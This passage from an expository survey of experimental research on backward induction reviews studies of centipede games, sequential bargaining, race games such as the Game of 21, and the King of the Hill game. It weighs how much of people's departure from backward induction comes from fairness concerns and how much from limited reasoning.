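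They argue that a good fit is informative only to the extent that the extra assumptions behind it rule out other results, but they don't conclude that the theory is wrong. Goeree and colleagues reply that researchers nearly always make such assumptions, taking the disturbances to be independent and identically distributed. A player with two options must then choose the better one at least half the time. The logit meets this condition and has only one adjustable parameter to fit the take rates at every node. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, had already proposed restricting the response itself, so that better actions are more likely and an action becomes more likely when its own expected payoff rises and the others stay the same.

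These replies answer the charge that the model can explain anything, but they also mean that data can contradict it. In the first round of the American six-move constant-sum game, passing at node 1 was worth less on average than taking, yet 21 of 29 first movers passed. When Kawagoe and Takizawa fitted the logit model to those games, it predicted that 52% would take at node 1, but only 28% did. For the ten-move game, the best-fitting precision was zero, so the model fitted no better than a coin toss at each node. The samples are small, however, and Fey and his coauthors fitted whole sessions, in which players had time to learn what others do. Players in the first round had no such chance, so the requirement that beliefs be correct is hardest to defend there. Kawagoe and Takizawa prefer level-k models, which drop that requirement.

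A stricter test keeps the precision fixed from one game to another. Haile and colleagues consider such comparisons more promising than checking the fit in a single game, but note that most studies estimate a new value each time. Fey and his coauthors found that the best value changed as players gained experience, which is reasonable if practice reduces mistakes. The difference in the original experiment, where the best value was 1.70 for four moves and 0.61 for six, is harder to explain because the games differ only in length. People may be less precise about larger sums, or the formula may miss something about longer games.

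More recent work relies less on the formula. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) tests quantal response without assuming a particular distribution of errors. In a series of matching-pennies games, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, the test rejected quantal response for the subjects as a group but failed to reject it for more than half of the individual subjects. In *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and colleagues address the same concern with a version of quantal response that predicts a set of possible outcomes instead of a single one.

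### What players believed

None of these models uses direct measurements of beliefs. Wang (2023), in *Belief and higher-order belief in the centipede games*, asked players about their beliefs in a growing-pot game and a constant-sum game, each with three nodes. The design, described in a working paper with the same title (Wang, 2015), also addresses a weakness in the comparison between the earlier experiments. In both games, a selfish first mover needed a 1/3 chance of a pass in return to justify passing, and a selfish second mover needed a 2/3 chance. Because these thresholds were the same, they could not explain any extra passing in the growing-pot game.

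The subjects were 120 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, half in each game, who played 15 rounds against changing opponents. They stated in advance what they would do at each node. First movers then predicted whether the second mover had chosen to pass. Second movers estimated the probability of each possible combination of the first mover's plan and prediction. If the first mover passed, the second mover was told and estimated these probabilities again. Subjects earned money for accurate answers.

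Players in both roles passed more often in the growing-pot game, although the evidence was weaker for first movers (*p* = 0.058) than for second movers (*p* = 0.037). Wang called players rational if their choice earned them the most money on average given their stated beliefs. Both players in a pair met this standard more often in the constant-sum game. First movers in that game were also more likely to be rational and to expect a rational choice from the second mover. Second movers were more confident in the first mover's rationality in the constant-sum game, but the difference could be due to chance. Their confidence rose over the rounds in that game, and Wang found no such rise in the growing-pot game.

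Wang's definition of rationality counts only a player's own money, so someone who passes because she likes to see both players earn more is irrational by this standard, however carefully she has thought. The results therefore don't show that an increasing total makes people reason worse. Healy avoided this problem by asking subjects how they valued each ending. Wang's own explanation is that some players care about the total and others don't know how many such players there are, which makes it harder to predict what an opponent will do or expect. The constant-sum game removes that source of uncertainty.

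In the constant-sum game, an unexpected pass could still shake players' confidence. Second movers who learned that the first mover had passed were seldom certain that he had a rational plan and that he expected them to pass in return. If anything, they were certain of this less often than second movers in the growing-pot game, where a wish for a larger total easily explains the pass.

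## Does fairness explain why bargainers depart from backward induction?

Fairness is a more obvious motive in bargaining than in the centipede game, because most people have a settled view of how two strangers should divide five dollars and few have one about when to stop passing. Researchers have therefore used bargaining experiments to estimate how much of the departure from backward induction comes from fairness and how much from limits on reasoning.

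In alternating-offer bargaining, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the sum shrinks and the players switch roles. If they reject every proposal, neither gets anything. Economists call the one-round version the ultimatum game.

*Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses* (Camerer and Johnson, 1993) used a three-round game in which the sum starts at $5.00 and halves after each rejection. The table shows the solution, worked out from the last round to the first, assuming both players care only about money.

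| Round | Sum | Who proposes | What the other player gets by rejecting | Proposer keeps | Other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.25 | First player | $0 | $1.25 | $0 |
| 2 | $2.50 | Second player | $1.25 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| 1 | $5.00 | First player | $1.25 | $3.75 | $1.25 |

In round 3, the second player gets nothing by rejecting, so the first player can keep the whole $1.25, or all but a cent of it. In round 2, the second player must offer him $1.25, which leaves her $1.25. She can't get more than that by rejecting in round 1, so the first player offers her $1.25 then and keeps $3.75.

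People usually offer more than backward induction predicts. They may want to be fair, or fear that the other player will reject a low offer, but short-sighted reasoning can have the same effect. Suppose a selfish first player looks only one round ahead. He sees that the second player will make the proposal in round 2 and assumes that she could then keep the whole $2.50. He will offer her $2.50 now, the same amount that someone who believes in equal shares would offer.

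### The early dispute

The argument began with the ultimatum game. Zwick and Mak write in *Gaming with Fairness* that proposers usually offered far more than the smallest amount a selfish person would accept, and that responders often rejected offers of less than half. Since this game has no later rounds to think through, many researchers took the result as evidence about preferences. They then disagreed over whether the same preferences explained behavior in longer games.

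Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1985) had subjects play a two-round game twice. Berninghaus, Güth and Schosser (2012), in *Backward induction or forward reasoning?*, report that opening offers were close to half the first time and moved clearly towards the equilibrium the second time. Binmore and his coauthors concluded that people learn: those facing an unfamiliar problem settle on equal division as an obvious compromise, then drop it once they understand the game. Güth and Tietz disagreed. They found that people did not play the equilibrium when it was unfair, and wrote that it "loses all its predictive power when its payoff implications become socially unacceptable".

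Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel (1988) varied the sums and the number of rounds, and their results supported neither side. The most common first offer equaled the sum available in round 2, however many rounds the game had. That is the equilibrium offer in a two-round game, because the second player makes the last proposal and could keep everything, but it is too high in a longer game. Subjects who look one round ahead can therefore appear to be solving the whole game if researchers test them only on two-round games.

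Ochs and Roth (1989) found first offers between the equilibrium and an equal split. Responders rejected a substantial share of them, and some then asked for less than they had just turned down. In the $5.00 game, for example, a second player might reject $1.50 and then ask for $1.25, half of the remaining $2.50. Zwick and Mak report that Ochs and Roth saw this as a sign that bargainers cared about more than money. They concluded only that people dislike unfair treatment and look for the least that the other side will accept, not that people try to be fair.

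Poor foresight could also produce some of these counterproposals. A responder might reject $1.50 because she hopes for $2.00 in the next round, and realize only when her turn comes that the other player is unlikely to settle for 50 cents.

### Would fair-minded people still work backward?

By 2001, most researchers agreed that both fairness and limited reasoning mattered, but they had found it hard to say how much each mattered (Crawford, 2001, *Introduction to Experimental Game Theory*). Crawford's paper introduced a journal issue with two new attempts to find out.

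Binmore, McCarthy and colleagues (2002), in *A Backward Induction Experiment*, allowed for the possibility that people care about each other's payoffs and asked whether such people still work backward. To do so, they divided backward induction into its parts. Besides choosing rationally, players must satisfy two conditions:

- Subgame consistency: people play a subgame the same way whether it stands alone or forms part of a larger game.
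- Truncation consistency: replacing a subgame with the payoffs it leads to does not change how people play the rest of the game.

These conditions correspond to the two steps that backward induction repeats: solving the last part of the game by itself, then replacing that part with the result.

Neither condition requires selfishness. Suppose a two-round game ends with the second player proposing how to divide $50, and both players get nothing if the first player rejects her proposal. A selfish second player would keep nearly all of it, while one who dislikes inequality might offer $20. She should also offer $20 if the experimenter gives her the same $50 to divide in a separate game, because the possible payoffs to each player are the same in both games. Her concern for fairness gives her no reason to offer different amounts.

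Suppose everyone expects round 2 to end with $30 for the second player and $20 for the first. The experimenter could cancel round 2 and pay those amounts if the second player rejects the opening offer. The opening offer would have the same consequences as before, so neither a fair-minded first player nor a selfish one would have a reason to change it.

To test the two conditions, Binmore and colleagues compared two-stage bargaining games with one-stage games in which the players received preset payoffs after a rejection. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021), which fits a newer model to the data, gives the payoffs for one of the one-stage games. The first player demands some part of 100. If the second player accepts, she gets the rest, and if she rejects, each player receives a preset amount. The researchers varied these amounts to see how strongly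 people respond to the payoffs after a rejection. According to Crawford, each subject played four games for twenty rounds each, with changing partners.

Subjects violated both conditions. Proposers were less aggressive in the second stage of a two-stage game than in an equivalent one-stage game. Subjects also responded less to a change in the expected value of a subgame that followed a rejection than to an equal change in a fixed payoff after a rejection, though the two changes should have had about the same effect.

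People who look ahead only roughly would likely show this weaker response to subgames. Someone who ignored the second stage would not respond to its value at all, while someone who worked it out exactly would treat it like a fixed payoff. Risk may also play a part, since the preset amounts are certain but the result of further bargaining is not, and a cautious player may value an uncertain extra dollar at less than a dollar.

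Poor foresight is a weaker explanation for the milder proposals in the second stage, because that stage is the last and the proposer only has to predict whether her opponent will accept. Anger doesn't fit either, since we would expect a player who has just rejected a bad offer to ask for more. She may instead be cautious because an opponent who demanded a lot in the first stage may refuse a small share in the second. Selection is also a problem, because fair-minded people reject more offers and so make more of the second-stage proposals. Having the same subjects play several games helps with this, because the researchers could account for differences between individuals.

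The experiment therefore counts against one version of the fairness explanation, in which people reason correctly, know one another's preferences, and care only about the final amount each player receives. It does not rule out explanations in which preferences depend on how the other player has behaved, or in which beliefs change during the game.

Binmore and colleagues did not treat the violations simply as mistakes. Levitt and colleagues quote them as concluding that backward induction would be compelling if games were complete and literal descriptions of how people interact, but that economists typically use games as models of something more complicated. On this view, a proposal that follows a failed one may differ from a fresh proposal in ways that matter to the players but are missing from the game tree.

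### What bargainers look at

Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) studied reasoning more directly in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, using a method that Camerer and Johnson had introduced to bargaining research in 1993. Subjects played three-round games on a computer that hid the sum for each round behind a box. They could open the boxes as often as they liked at no cost, while the MouseLab software recorded which ones they opened, in what order and for how long. The sums and partners changed from game to game, which limited learning and gave players no reason to build a reputation.

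The record of what people looked at is useful because different ways of thinking can lead to the same offer. The next table gives some examples for the $5.00 game. Berninghaus and colleagues report that Johnson's team considered three of them: offering 40% at once, expecting an equal split in round 2, and full backward induction.

| How the first player chooses an offer | Later sums needed | Offer |
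|---|---|---|
| Splits the money equally | None | $2.50 |
| Offers 40% at once | None | $2.00 |
| Assumes the second player could keep everything in round 2 | Round 2 | $2.50 |
| Expects an equal split in round 2 | Round 2 | $1.25 |
| Uses backward induction | Rounds 2 and 3 | $1.25 |

A first player who offers $1.25 may therefore have used backward induction, or he may have looked only one round ahead and assumed that the second player would split $2.50 equally. If he never opened the box for round 3, he can't have used backward induction.

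Johnson and colleagues expected someone using backward induction to look up the last sum first, then the one before it, and to move mostly from later rounds to earlier ones. They checked this by teaching some subjects to work backward, and those subjects did tend to search this way. Untrained subjects didn't look at the sums in the order or for the time that backward induction requires, and the published paper says their searches showed limited lookahead. The untrained subjects' average offer was $2.11, or 42% of the sum.

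Subjects whose searches were closer to the backward pattern also made offers and responses closer to the equilibrium. The search data help predict what people do, but they can't establish why. Someone who has already decided on an equal split doesn't need the later sums and may never look at them, even if she could easily solve the game. And since there are only three numbers, a good reasoner could read them in forward order, remember them and then work backward. Researchers have since used eye-tracking and spoken reasoning to study how people think in other games, but Johnson and colleagues changed the opponent instead.

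### Dividing the gap between fairness and reasoning

Some subjects bargained with "robots", computer players that followed the subgame-perfect equilibrium. Because subjects knew this, they had no one to be kind to and no reason to fear that an offended opponent would reject a low offer. After a few games, the experimenters taught them backward induction. In the working-paper version of the study, also titled *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (1998) report the following average offers.

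| Opponent | Instruction in backward induction | Average offer | Difference from the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | No | $2.11 | +$0.86 |
| Robot | No | $1.84 | +$0.59 |
| Robot | Yes | $1.22 | −$0.03 |

Replacing the human opponent with a robot lowered the average offer by 27 cents, or 31% of the 86-cent gap between the average offer and the backward-induction prediction. If playing a robot removes only concerns about fairness, the remaining 59 cents, or 69%, must come from faulty or missing reasoning. Johnson and colleagues concluded that limited computation explained most of the departure and fairness explained some of it.

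The results are strong evidence that fairness is not the whole explanation. A person who dislikes inequality among people but reasons correctly should offer a robot $1.25, but untrained subjects offered much more. Their offers fell to the equilibrium after instruction, so they evidently could learn to do the calculation but had not known the method or had not thought to use it.

The exact division is less certain, partly because the 27 cents includes more than the proposer's own sense of fairness. A selfish proposer will also offer more to a person than to a robot if he expects people to reject unfair offers. He may also expect people, unlike robots, to miscalculate.

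An experiment by Weg and Zwick (1994) suggests how much the fear of refusal can matter. Pairs bargained over $20 for a theoretically unlimited number of rounds. Each round of delay cost one player $2.00 and the other 10 cents, so in equilibrium the low-cost player should get nearly everything. In one version, players could also quit, leaving both with nothing except their accumulated costs. By the third time they played, low-cost players who made the opening offer got at least 80% of the money in 59% of games when quitting was impossible, but in none when it was possible. Zwick and Mak report that high-cost players quit in only 4 of 108 games, so their opponents seem to have demanded less merely because quitting was an option. The threat to quit would not be credible if everyone were selfish, but a player who would rather lose a little than accept an insulting share might carry it out.

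Habit creates a problem in the other direction. People learn rules such as "offer a bit less than half" by dealing with other people, and they may follow them with a machine because the situation looks familiar. If so, some of the 59 cents comes from a habit of fairness. Zwick and Mak describe a later experiment by Binmore and colleagues (2007) in which subjects first practiced against robots programmed to settle on a particular outcome, such as an equal division. When the subjects played one another, they started with the outcome they had practiced and only gradually moved to an equilibrium. Such habits are hard to separate from limited reasoning, since people rely on habits partly to avoid working things out.

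Besides improving subjects' reasoning, the instruction showed them how a player gets to keep $3.75, which may have suggested that a low offer was the right answer, or at least an acceptable one.

Finally, the share of the gap attributed to reasoning may depend on whether training or the switch to robot opponents is considered first. Johnson and colleagues also had trained subjects bargain with untrained ones, and offers ended up halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11, or about $1.68. If trained proposers offered this amount to untrained people, then training lowered offers to people by 43 cents, and replacing the people with robots lowered them by another 46 cents, to $1.22. Reasoning would then account for about half of the gap instead of 69%.

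The two answers differ because the changes reinforce each other. Training is more useful against a robot, which will certainly accept a low offer, than against a person, who may not. A proposer also gains more from facing a robot if he knows how little it will accept. So no single percentage describes the role of fairness. The calculation also assumes that the halfway figure applies to trained proposers. If it is an average of low offers from trained subjects and high offers from untrained ones, training accounts for more than half.

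### Do generous offers pay?

Proposers who offer nearly half may be choosing well even if they care only about money. We can check this with data from Berninghaus and colleagues. In their experiment in Jena, 248 people played four games with a maximum of two, three, four and five rounds, in that order. The sum to divide in the first round was always 100 tokens, each worth five euro cents. After a rejection, the game continued with a certain probability, and otherwise both players got nothing.

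In the three-round game, if the first offer is rejected, play continues to round 2 with probability 0.4, and the sum there is 84. If the second offer is also rejected, play continues to round 3 with probability 0.6, and the sum there is 40. The first player could keep all 40 in round 3, so in round 2 he will accept 0.6 × 40 = 24, which leaves the second player 60. In round 1, the chance of getting that 60 is worth 0.4 × 60 = 24 to her, so in equilibrium the first player should offer her 24.

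| Maximum rounds | Equilibrium offer | Average offer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.0 | 44.2 |
| 3 | 24.0 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 24.0 | 43.3 |
| 5 | 25.5 | 44.8 |

The average offer was nearly the same in the longer games as in the two-round game, although the equilibrium offer was about a third lower. Across all four games, responders accepted every offer of 50, but only about 73% of offers from 40 to just under 45, and about half of those from 35 to just under 40. A proposer who offered 40 could therefore expect at most about 0.73 × 60 = 44 tokens from the first round, compared with a certain 50 from an equal split. He might earn something more after a rejection, but the game often ended there. Berninghaus and colleagues conclude that offering less than 45 was not worthwhile, so even a selfish proposer who had solved the game perfectly would have earned more by offering more than the equilibrium amount.

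These researchers also studied how people reasoned. Players knew the first sum and the maximum number of rounds, but before the first offer they had to pay one token for each later sum or probability they wanted to see. About a third of the participants chose equal splits however long the game was. Judging by the offers and purchases, most of the others used backward induction in the two-round game if its result was socially acceptable. With three rounds they considered only the near future, and in longer games they defaulted to equal splits without considering how the game would end.

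This looks like a limit on reasoning that appears after two rounds, but there are other explanations. In the two-round game, working backward means looking just one round ahead, so success there is weak evidence of backward induction in general. Everyone played the shortest game first, so the results can't separate the effect of length from that of experience. A full solution also became more expensive, requiring two numbers in the shortest game and eight in the longest. And since low offers were seldom profitable, proposers had little reason to buy numbers they could use only to work out how low the equilibrium offer was.

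### When the game is harder to solve

All these attempts to separate fairness from reasoning treat people's concern for fairness as roughly constant. But in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) found that this concern grew when the game became harder to solve.

In their games, three people divide a sum by majority vote, so a proposer needs only one other vote and should look for the partner who will accept the least. It can be surprisingly difficult to tell who that is. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol have a dollar to divide and make one proposal each, in that order. If all three proposals fail, Alice gets 20 cents, Bob 30 and Carol 40. Carol looks like the most expensive partner, but backward induction shows that she will accept nothing at all:

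1. In round 3, Carol needs one vote. Alice's is the cheaper, so Carol gives her 20 cents and keeps 80.
2. In round 2, Bob can also win Alice's vote for 20 cents. He keeps 80 and gives Carol nothing.
3. In round 1, Carol can therefore expect nothing if Alice's proposal fails. Alice can keep the whole dollar and still have Carol's vote, since Carol has nothing to gain by refusing.

The subjects were students at Caltech and at the University of California at Irvine, where average mathematics scores are lower. The games had one, two or three rounds, and the researchers analyzed only the choices of subjects who already had experience with them.

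When Caltech students made an offer to the weaker partner alone, they kept an average of 77% of the money in one-round games, 69% in two-round games and just over half in three-round games. They split the money equally with that partner in 9% of such offers in one-round games, 7% in two-round games and 62% in three-round games. At Irvine, equal splits rose from 12% of such offers in one-round games to as much as 90% in some three-round games. Although these splits were equal between the two partners, they were hardly fair to everyone, because the third person got less than 5% of the money. The proposer also often chose the wrong partner.

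The votes changed in a similar way. Voters at Caltech showed no sign of caring about fairness in games of one or two rounds, but they did care in games of three. At Irvine, fairness began to matter with two rounds. A fixed taste for fairness should have affected votes in the short games too. Agranov and colleagues suggest that people turn to equal division when they can't tell how strong their position is, or doubt that others can tell. Given how people voted, proposers' offers to weak partners were close to the most profitable available.

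This finding makes the robot experiment harder to interpret. Training improved subjects' reasoning, and under Johnson's method the entire fall in offers afterward would count as an effect of better reasoning. But if people fall back on fairness when they can't work out an answer, training could also have lowered offers by making equal shares matter less to them.

The effect of length varies between experiments. In the two-player games of Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, outcomes were less equal with two rounds than with one. Agranov and colleagues describe the early evidence from such games as mixed. Their own result may also depend partly on how much a voter loses by insisting on fairness, a factor that Zwick and Mak consider important in bargaining generally. A voter who rejects an unfair offer in the last round must accept whatever follows, while a voter in the first of three rounds can hope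 for a better proposal. Voters therefore seem to lose less by insisting on fairness in the longer game. Carol's hope for a better proposal is justified only if Bob fails to see that he can leave her out.

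## How many steps back do people reason?

Fairness is much less likely to affect play in race games than in bargaining. In these games, two players take turns adding a small number to a running total, and whoever reaches the target wins everything, so a player can be generous only by letting the opponent win. Beliefs about the opponent also matter less, because at any point one of the players can force a win.

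A race to 6 in which players add 1 or 2 at a time is short enough to solve in full. A player who brings the total to 3 will win, because the opponent must then make it 4 or 5, and she can reach 6 from either. The first mover must start with 1 or 2, and the second mover can get to 3 from both, so the second mover can always win.

The same argument works for any target *m* and any range of moves from 1 to *k*. If a player brings the total to *m* − (*k* + 1) and the opponent adds *j*, the remaining *k* + 1 − *j* is between 1 and *k*, so the player can add it and reach the target. This makes *m* − (*k* + 1) a key number, a total from which the player who reached it can force a win. Repeating the argument with this number as the target gives the earlier key numbers *m* − 2(*k* + 1), *m* − 3(*k* + 1) and so on back to the start. To get from one key number to the next, the player adds whatever makes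 the opponent's move and her own sum to *k* + 1. The first mover can force a win unless *m* is a multiple of *k* + 1, in which case the second mover can.

Race games test only part of what backward induction requires. Brosig-Koch, Heinrich and Helbach note in *Exploring the capability to reason backwards* that a player doesn't have to work out the opponent's best move, because she has a winning reply to every move. They therefore call the skill "backward analysis". A player who succeeds has reasoned back from the end of the game, but has not had to rely on her opponent to do the same.

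### The Game of 21

In the Game of 21, players again add 1 or 2, so the key numbers are the multiples of three and the second mover can always win. In *Epiphany in the Game of 21*, Dufwenberg, Sundaram and Butler (2010) had 72 people play five rounds of this game and five rounds of the race to 6. The Game of 21 came first for 42 of them, and the race to 6 came first for the other 30.

*How and when we develop our strategic reasoning* (2021), an economics blog post about the experiment, reports that second movers played the long game perfectly in 49 of 179 cases, or 27%. Among people who started with the long game, only 2 of 20 second movers played it perfectly in the first round. Luck explains few of the successes, because a second mover who chose at random until she could win at once would hit all six earlier key numbers only one time in 64. In the race to 6, she would play perfectly half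 the time, so success there is much weaker evidence of reasoning.

People who had played the short game first did better in the long one. They played it perfectly 37% of the time, compared with 21% for those who started with the long game, and those of them who worked out the strategy did so earlier on average. Most people realized during the short game that they might be able to solve it by calculation, and they may have looked for a similar solution in the long one. But they could also have carried over the answer itself, because 3 and 6 are key numbers in both games.

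The "epiphany" of the title is the point after which a player makes no more mistakes. A player could reach that point without the sudden insight the word suggests, by learning one key number at a time. Brosig-Koch and colleagues quote Dufwenberg's team as finding that subjects seemed to work out the solution "in steps".

### Finding the key numbers one at a time

Gneezy, Rustichini and Vostroknutov (2010) studied this kind of learning in two races, one to 15 with moves of up to 3 and one to 17 with moves of up to 4. Mantovani (2012) reports that the subjects in their study discovered the key numbers in order, starting with the one closest to the target, so in the race to 15 they found 11 first, then 7, then 3. According to Brosig-Koch and colleagues, the subjects seemed to try working backward only after they had lost.

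With practice, people also came to spend relatively more time on a move when the opponent had just reached a key number than when they could reach one themselves. Once the opponent has reached a key number, every choice loses against good play. Mantovani found the same pattern in his own races and suggests that players realize they are about to lose and check whether they really are.

In *Experience and Abstract Reasoning in Learning Backward Induction*, Hawes, Vostroknutov and Rustichini (2012) used brain scans as well as choices to study how subjects learn. Their subjects converged on a step-by-step procedure similar to backward induction. Brosig-Koch and colleagues report that subjects improved incrementally.

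### A smaller prize on the way

People who discover the last key numbers first may be reasoning backward from the end of the game and giving up partway. Or they may not think about the end until they get close to it. Mantovani designed an experiment to tell these two explanations apart.

In his experiment, 96 students at the University of Milan-Bicocca raced from 1 to 66, moving 1 to 6 spaces at a time. The winner received 100 points, worth €10. For half of the students, a player who landed on 40 also received 30 points. Each student played eight games, always against a new opponent.

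| Prize | Key numbers |
|---|---|
| 100 points at 66 | 3, 10, 17, 24, 31, 38, 45, 52, 59, 66 |
| 30 points at 40 | 5, 12, 19, 26, 33, 40 |

A player who lands on 40 wins the small prize but lets the opponent add 5 and reach 45, a key number for winning the large prize at 66. Someone who reasons back from 66 should therefore aim for 38 and let the opponent collect the small prize. Someone who looks only a few moves ahead will learn how to reach 40 first, because they are not yet thinking as far ahead as 66.

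However, a player who has solved the whole game may still go for the small prize, hoping to win both if the opponent misses 45. Mantovani therefore let players announce privately, at any time, that they were going to win a particular prize. They earned one extra point for each space still to go if the claim was correct, and were fined if it was wrong. He calculated that, for almost any belief about the opponent, a player who knew how to win the large prize should claim it at once, even while pursuing the small one. Players who claimed only the small prize had therefore probably not yet solved the rest of the game.

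At the start of the race, about 80% of the players who could have reached the next key number for the large prize missed it, compared with 83% expected from random choice. In games with the small prize, errors on the path to 40 fell from over 90% to 45% as players approached 40, while errors on the path to 66 stayed high until late in the race and then dropped sharply. Players also tended to claim the small prize before the large one, the same order in which the errors fell, though claims are a noisy measure because 29% of them ended in a fine.

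The time players took to move also fits this account. Without the small prize, they spent about ten seconds on each move until they reached 40. The average then rose to about thirty seconds near 50 and fell back to ten by 60. With the small prize, move times also peaked between 20 and 40, at a similar height. Players who planned the whole race in advance would have done most of their thinking at the beginning.

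In the experiment discussed in *Limited backward induction* (Mantovani, 2015), most players discovered how to win a prize only when they were within about three key numbers of it. Mantovani estimates that players typically look two to four steps ahead, and concludes that most think strategically only about nearby decisions and do not reason back from the end.

A minority did much better. Some players made no mistakes or stopped making them almost at once, and in the last four games without the small prize, about 40% had no recorded mistakes. The share who had solved the game could be as low as half that, because a player whose opponent never leaves a key number has no chance to make a mistake. When the game included the small prize, players improved much less in their play for the large one.

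### Is it worth thinking early?

Players who ignore the early key numbers may be saving effort instead of failing to reason. If opponents also choose almost at random at the start, a player who misses 10 will probably get another chance at 17 or 24, and only the last few key numbers are likely to decide the race. A capable player could reasonably wait until then to start calculating.

This excuse does not apply when the opponent never makes a mistake. Grehl and Tutić (2015), in *Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games*, told 269 people in Leipzig that they would play races against a computer program that played perfectly. Each person started in a winning position and needed between two and five correct choices in a row to win, depending on the race. One mistake meant defeat. Grehl and Tutić describe their estimates of people's reasoning skills as "quite pessimistic" compared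 with earlier research.

Brosig-Koch and colleagues also had subjects play against a computer that took every key number it could reach. The subjects were German schoolchildren and university students, aged 6 to 23 in the main analysis. A treasure lay behind 2 to 28 stones, so the targets ranged from 3 to 29, counting the treasure. Players took turns removing up to four objects at a time. The subject always moved first and could always force a win.

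People won an average of 1.9 of the six races the first time they played the series and 2.3 the second time. Even the oldest students averaged fewer than three wins in the first series. Almost everyone could win the shortest race, in which the treasure was within reach from the start, and all but two of the first graders did. As a group, the subjects did no better than chance on their first attempt at the longest race.

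The experiment also tested whether people had looked at the end of the game. Bushes hid the stones, and players could clear them at no cost to see how far away the treasure was. Winners had almost always done this before their first move, but in the first series, players had also done it in 79% of the races they lost. So most losers knew where the race would end before they moved, but they couldn't work back from it, or perhaps didn't think to.

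### When each extra player reverses the answer

In a race game, the rule for getting from one key number to the next is always the same, so a player can notice it without understanding why it works. *King of the Hill* (Dufwenberg and Van Essen, 2016) turns an old puzzle about lions into an experiment in which the right answer is harder to guess.

A line of hungry lions faces a sleeping lamb. The first lion may eat the lamb, but if it does, it turns into a sleeping lamb itself and the next lion may eat it, and so on. Each lion most wants to eat without being eaten, but would rather go hungry than be eaten. A single lion will eat the lamb. With two lions, the first holds back, because the second would eat it. With three, the first can safely eat, because that leaves two lions, and the first of those will hold back. The lamb is therefore eaten only if the number of lions is odd.

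In the experiment, students at the University of Alabama could "charge the hill" and become king or stay idle and end the game. The king at the end received $8, a dethroned king received nothing, and everyone else received $4. Before learning their place in the line, players wrote down what they would do in each place. Each player moves only once, so there is no need to resolve the theorists' puzzle about what to expect from someone who has made a surprising move.

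Dufwenberg and Van Essen also tested a "ring" version, in which all the remaining players decide at the same time and the new king is chosen at random from those who charge. Backward induction gives the same pattern of charging and staying idle. The table shows how many players wrote down the complete solution. Between 17 and 24 people played each of the larger games, and some of them had played the two-player game first.

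| Players | Line, no earlier game | Line, after two-player game | Ring, no earlier game | Ring, after two-player game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | – | 79% | – |
| 3 | 24% | 59% | 4% | 42% |
| 4 | 19% | 43% | 0% | 17% |

Someone who tossed a coin for every decision would find the complete solution 25% of the time with two players, 13% with three and 6% with four. Most people therefore solved the two-player game by more than luck, but few solved a longer game unless they had played the short version first.

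The unsuccessful players' mistakes suggest where their reasoning stopped. Many planned to stay idle everywhere except in last place, where nobody could dethrone them. With either three or four players in line, this plan differs from the solution only at the third decision from the end. Staying idle is correct at the decision the fourth player adds, which may be why the success rate fell so little between three players and four. The 19% success rate with four players therefore doesn't mean that 19% of people reasoned four steps back.

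Kindness probably doesn't explain the failures, since 35 of 38 people in the two-player line planned to charge from last place, which gains the player $4 and costs the king $8. Doubt about other people's reasoning is a better candidate, because the solution here depends on beliefs about others, unlike in a race game. The first of three players should charge only if she thinks the second is at least 50% likely to stay idle. In the ring, two people could dethrone her, and each would have to be at least 77% likely to choose correctly. Players found the solution less often in the ring, but the groups were so small that the evidence for a difference is weak.

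Grehl and Tutić tested directly whether such doubts matter, using another puzzle. Each player could see everyone's type except her own and had to deduce it from what the others announced. People played both with one another and with a program they knew to be perfectly logical. Their beliefs about the other players' rationality did not explain how far they reasoned. However, players in this puzzle don't have to risk money on someone else's restraint, so the result may not carry over to *King of the Hill*.

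### A fixed horizon or an undiscovered method?

In all these experiments, most people play well near the end of a game but show little sign of knowing the solution a few decisions earlier. They may have a fixed horizon, a limit on how many moves they can follow in their heads. Or they may be able to work back one step but not have noticed that they can repeat it until they reach the start. Someone who discovered this method could solve games of almost any length, whereas someone with a fixed horizon would keep failing in longer ones.

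Some evidence suggests that people either reason backward through a whole problem or don't reason backward at all. *How and when we develop our strategic reasoning* describes an experiment by Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo in which three players each chose an object. The third had to match a feature of an object that everyone could see, the second had to match the third player's choice, and the first had to match the second's. The players chose at the same time, but they had to solve the problem backward, starting with the third player. Among schoolchildren and university students, nearly everyone solved either only the third player's problem or all three, so hardly anyone could work back one step but not two. Some very young children solved all three problems, and some young adults solved only the third player's.

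The chain had only three links, though, and each player just had to copy a feature of the next player's choice. In *King of the Hill*, which also took three steps, people had to reverse their answer at each step, and many got the last two decisions right but not the third from last. So whether someone appears to have a general method may depend on how much work each step takes.

Practice in race games did not usually bring the whole solution at once either. In the experiment by Brosig-Koch and colleagues, which used races to 21, only 13 of 146 people won the last race. Of those 13, six made their last mistake in the ninth of the twelve races, and three in the seventh. Similarly, in Mantovani's game with a small prize at 40, many players worked out how to reach 40 from some distance away but did not apply the same reasoning to 66 until they were close to it.

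People who can look only a fixed number of steps ahead can still learn gradually if they remember what they have found. A player in the Game of 21 who sees just far enough to learn that reaching 18 wins can treat 18 as the target in the next game and discover 15, then 12. After enough games she will play perfectly from the start, without ever looking further ahead than she did at first. Perfect play in a familiar race is therefore poor evidence that someone could solve a new one.

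A better test is to change the size of the moves, so that the old key numbers no longer work. The race to 6 and the Game of 21 had the same moves, and multiples of three were the key numbers in both. But between the two races that Gneezy and his coauthors used, the intermediate key numbers changed from 3, 7 and 11 to 2, 7 and 12. Brosig-Koch and colleagues report that few people who had learned to win the first race could win the second at the first attempt. Most had apparently learned which totals to aim for but not how to find them, although even someone who understood the method could have made a mistake in the new arithmetic.

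## Do chess masters do better?

Chess players spend years working out an opponent's replies before they move, so if practice teaches people to reason backward, they should be good at it. Two research teams tested this with the centipede game at chess tournaments. They used the same payoffs and similar procedures but got opposite results.

### Stopping in Spain, passing in America

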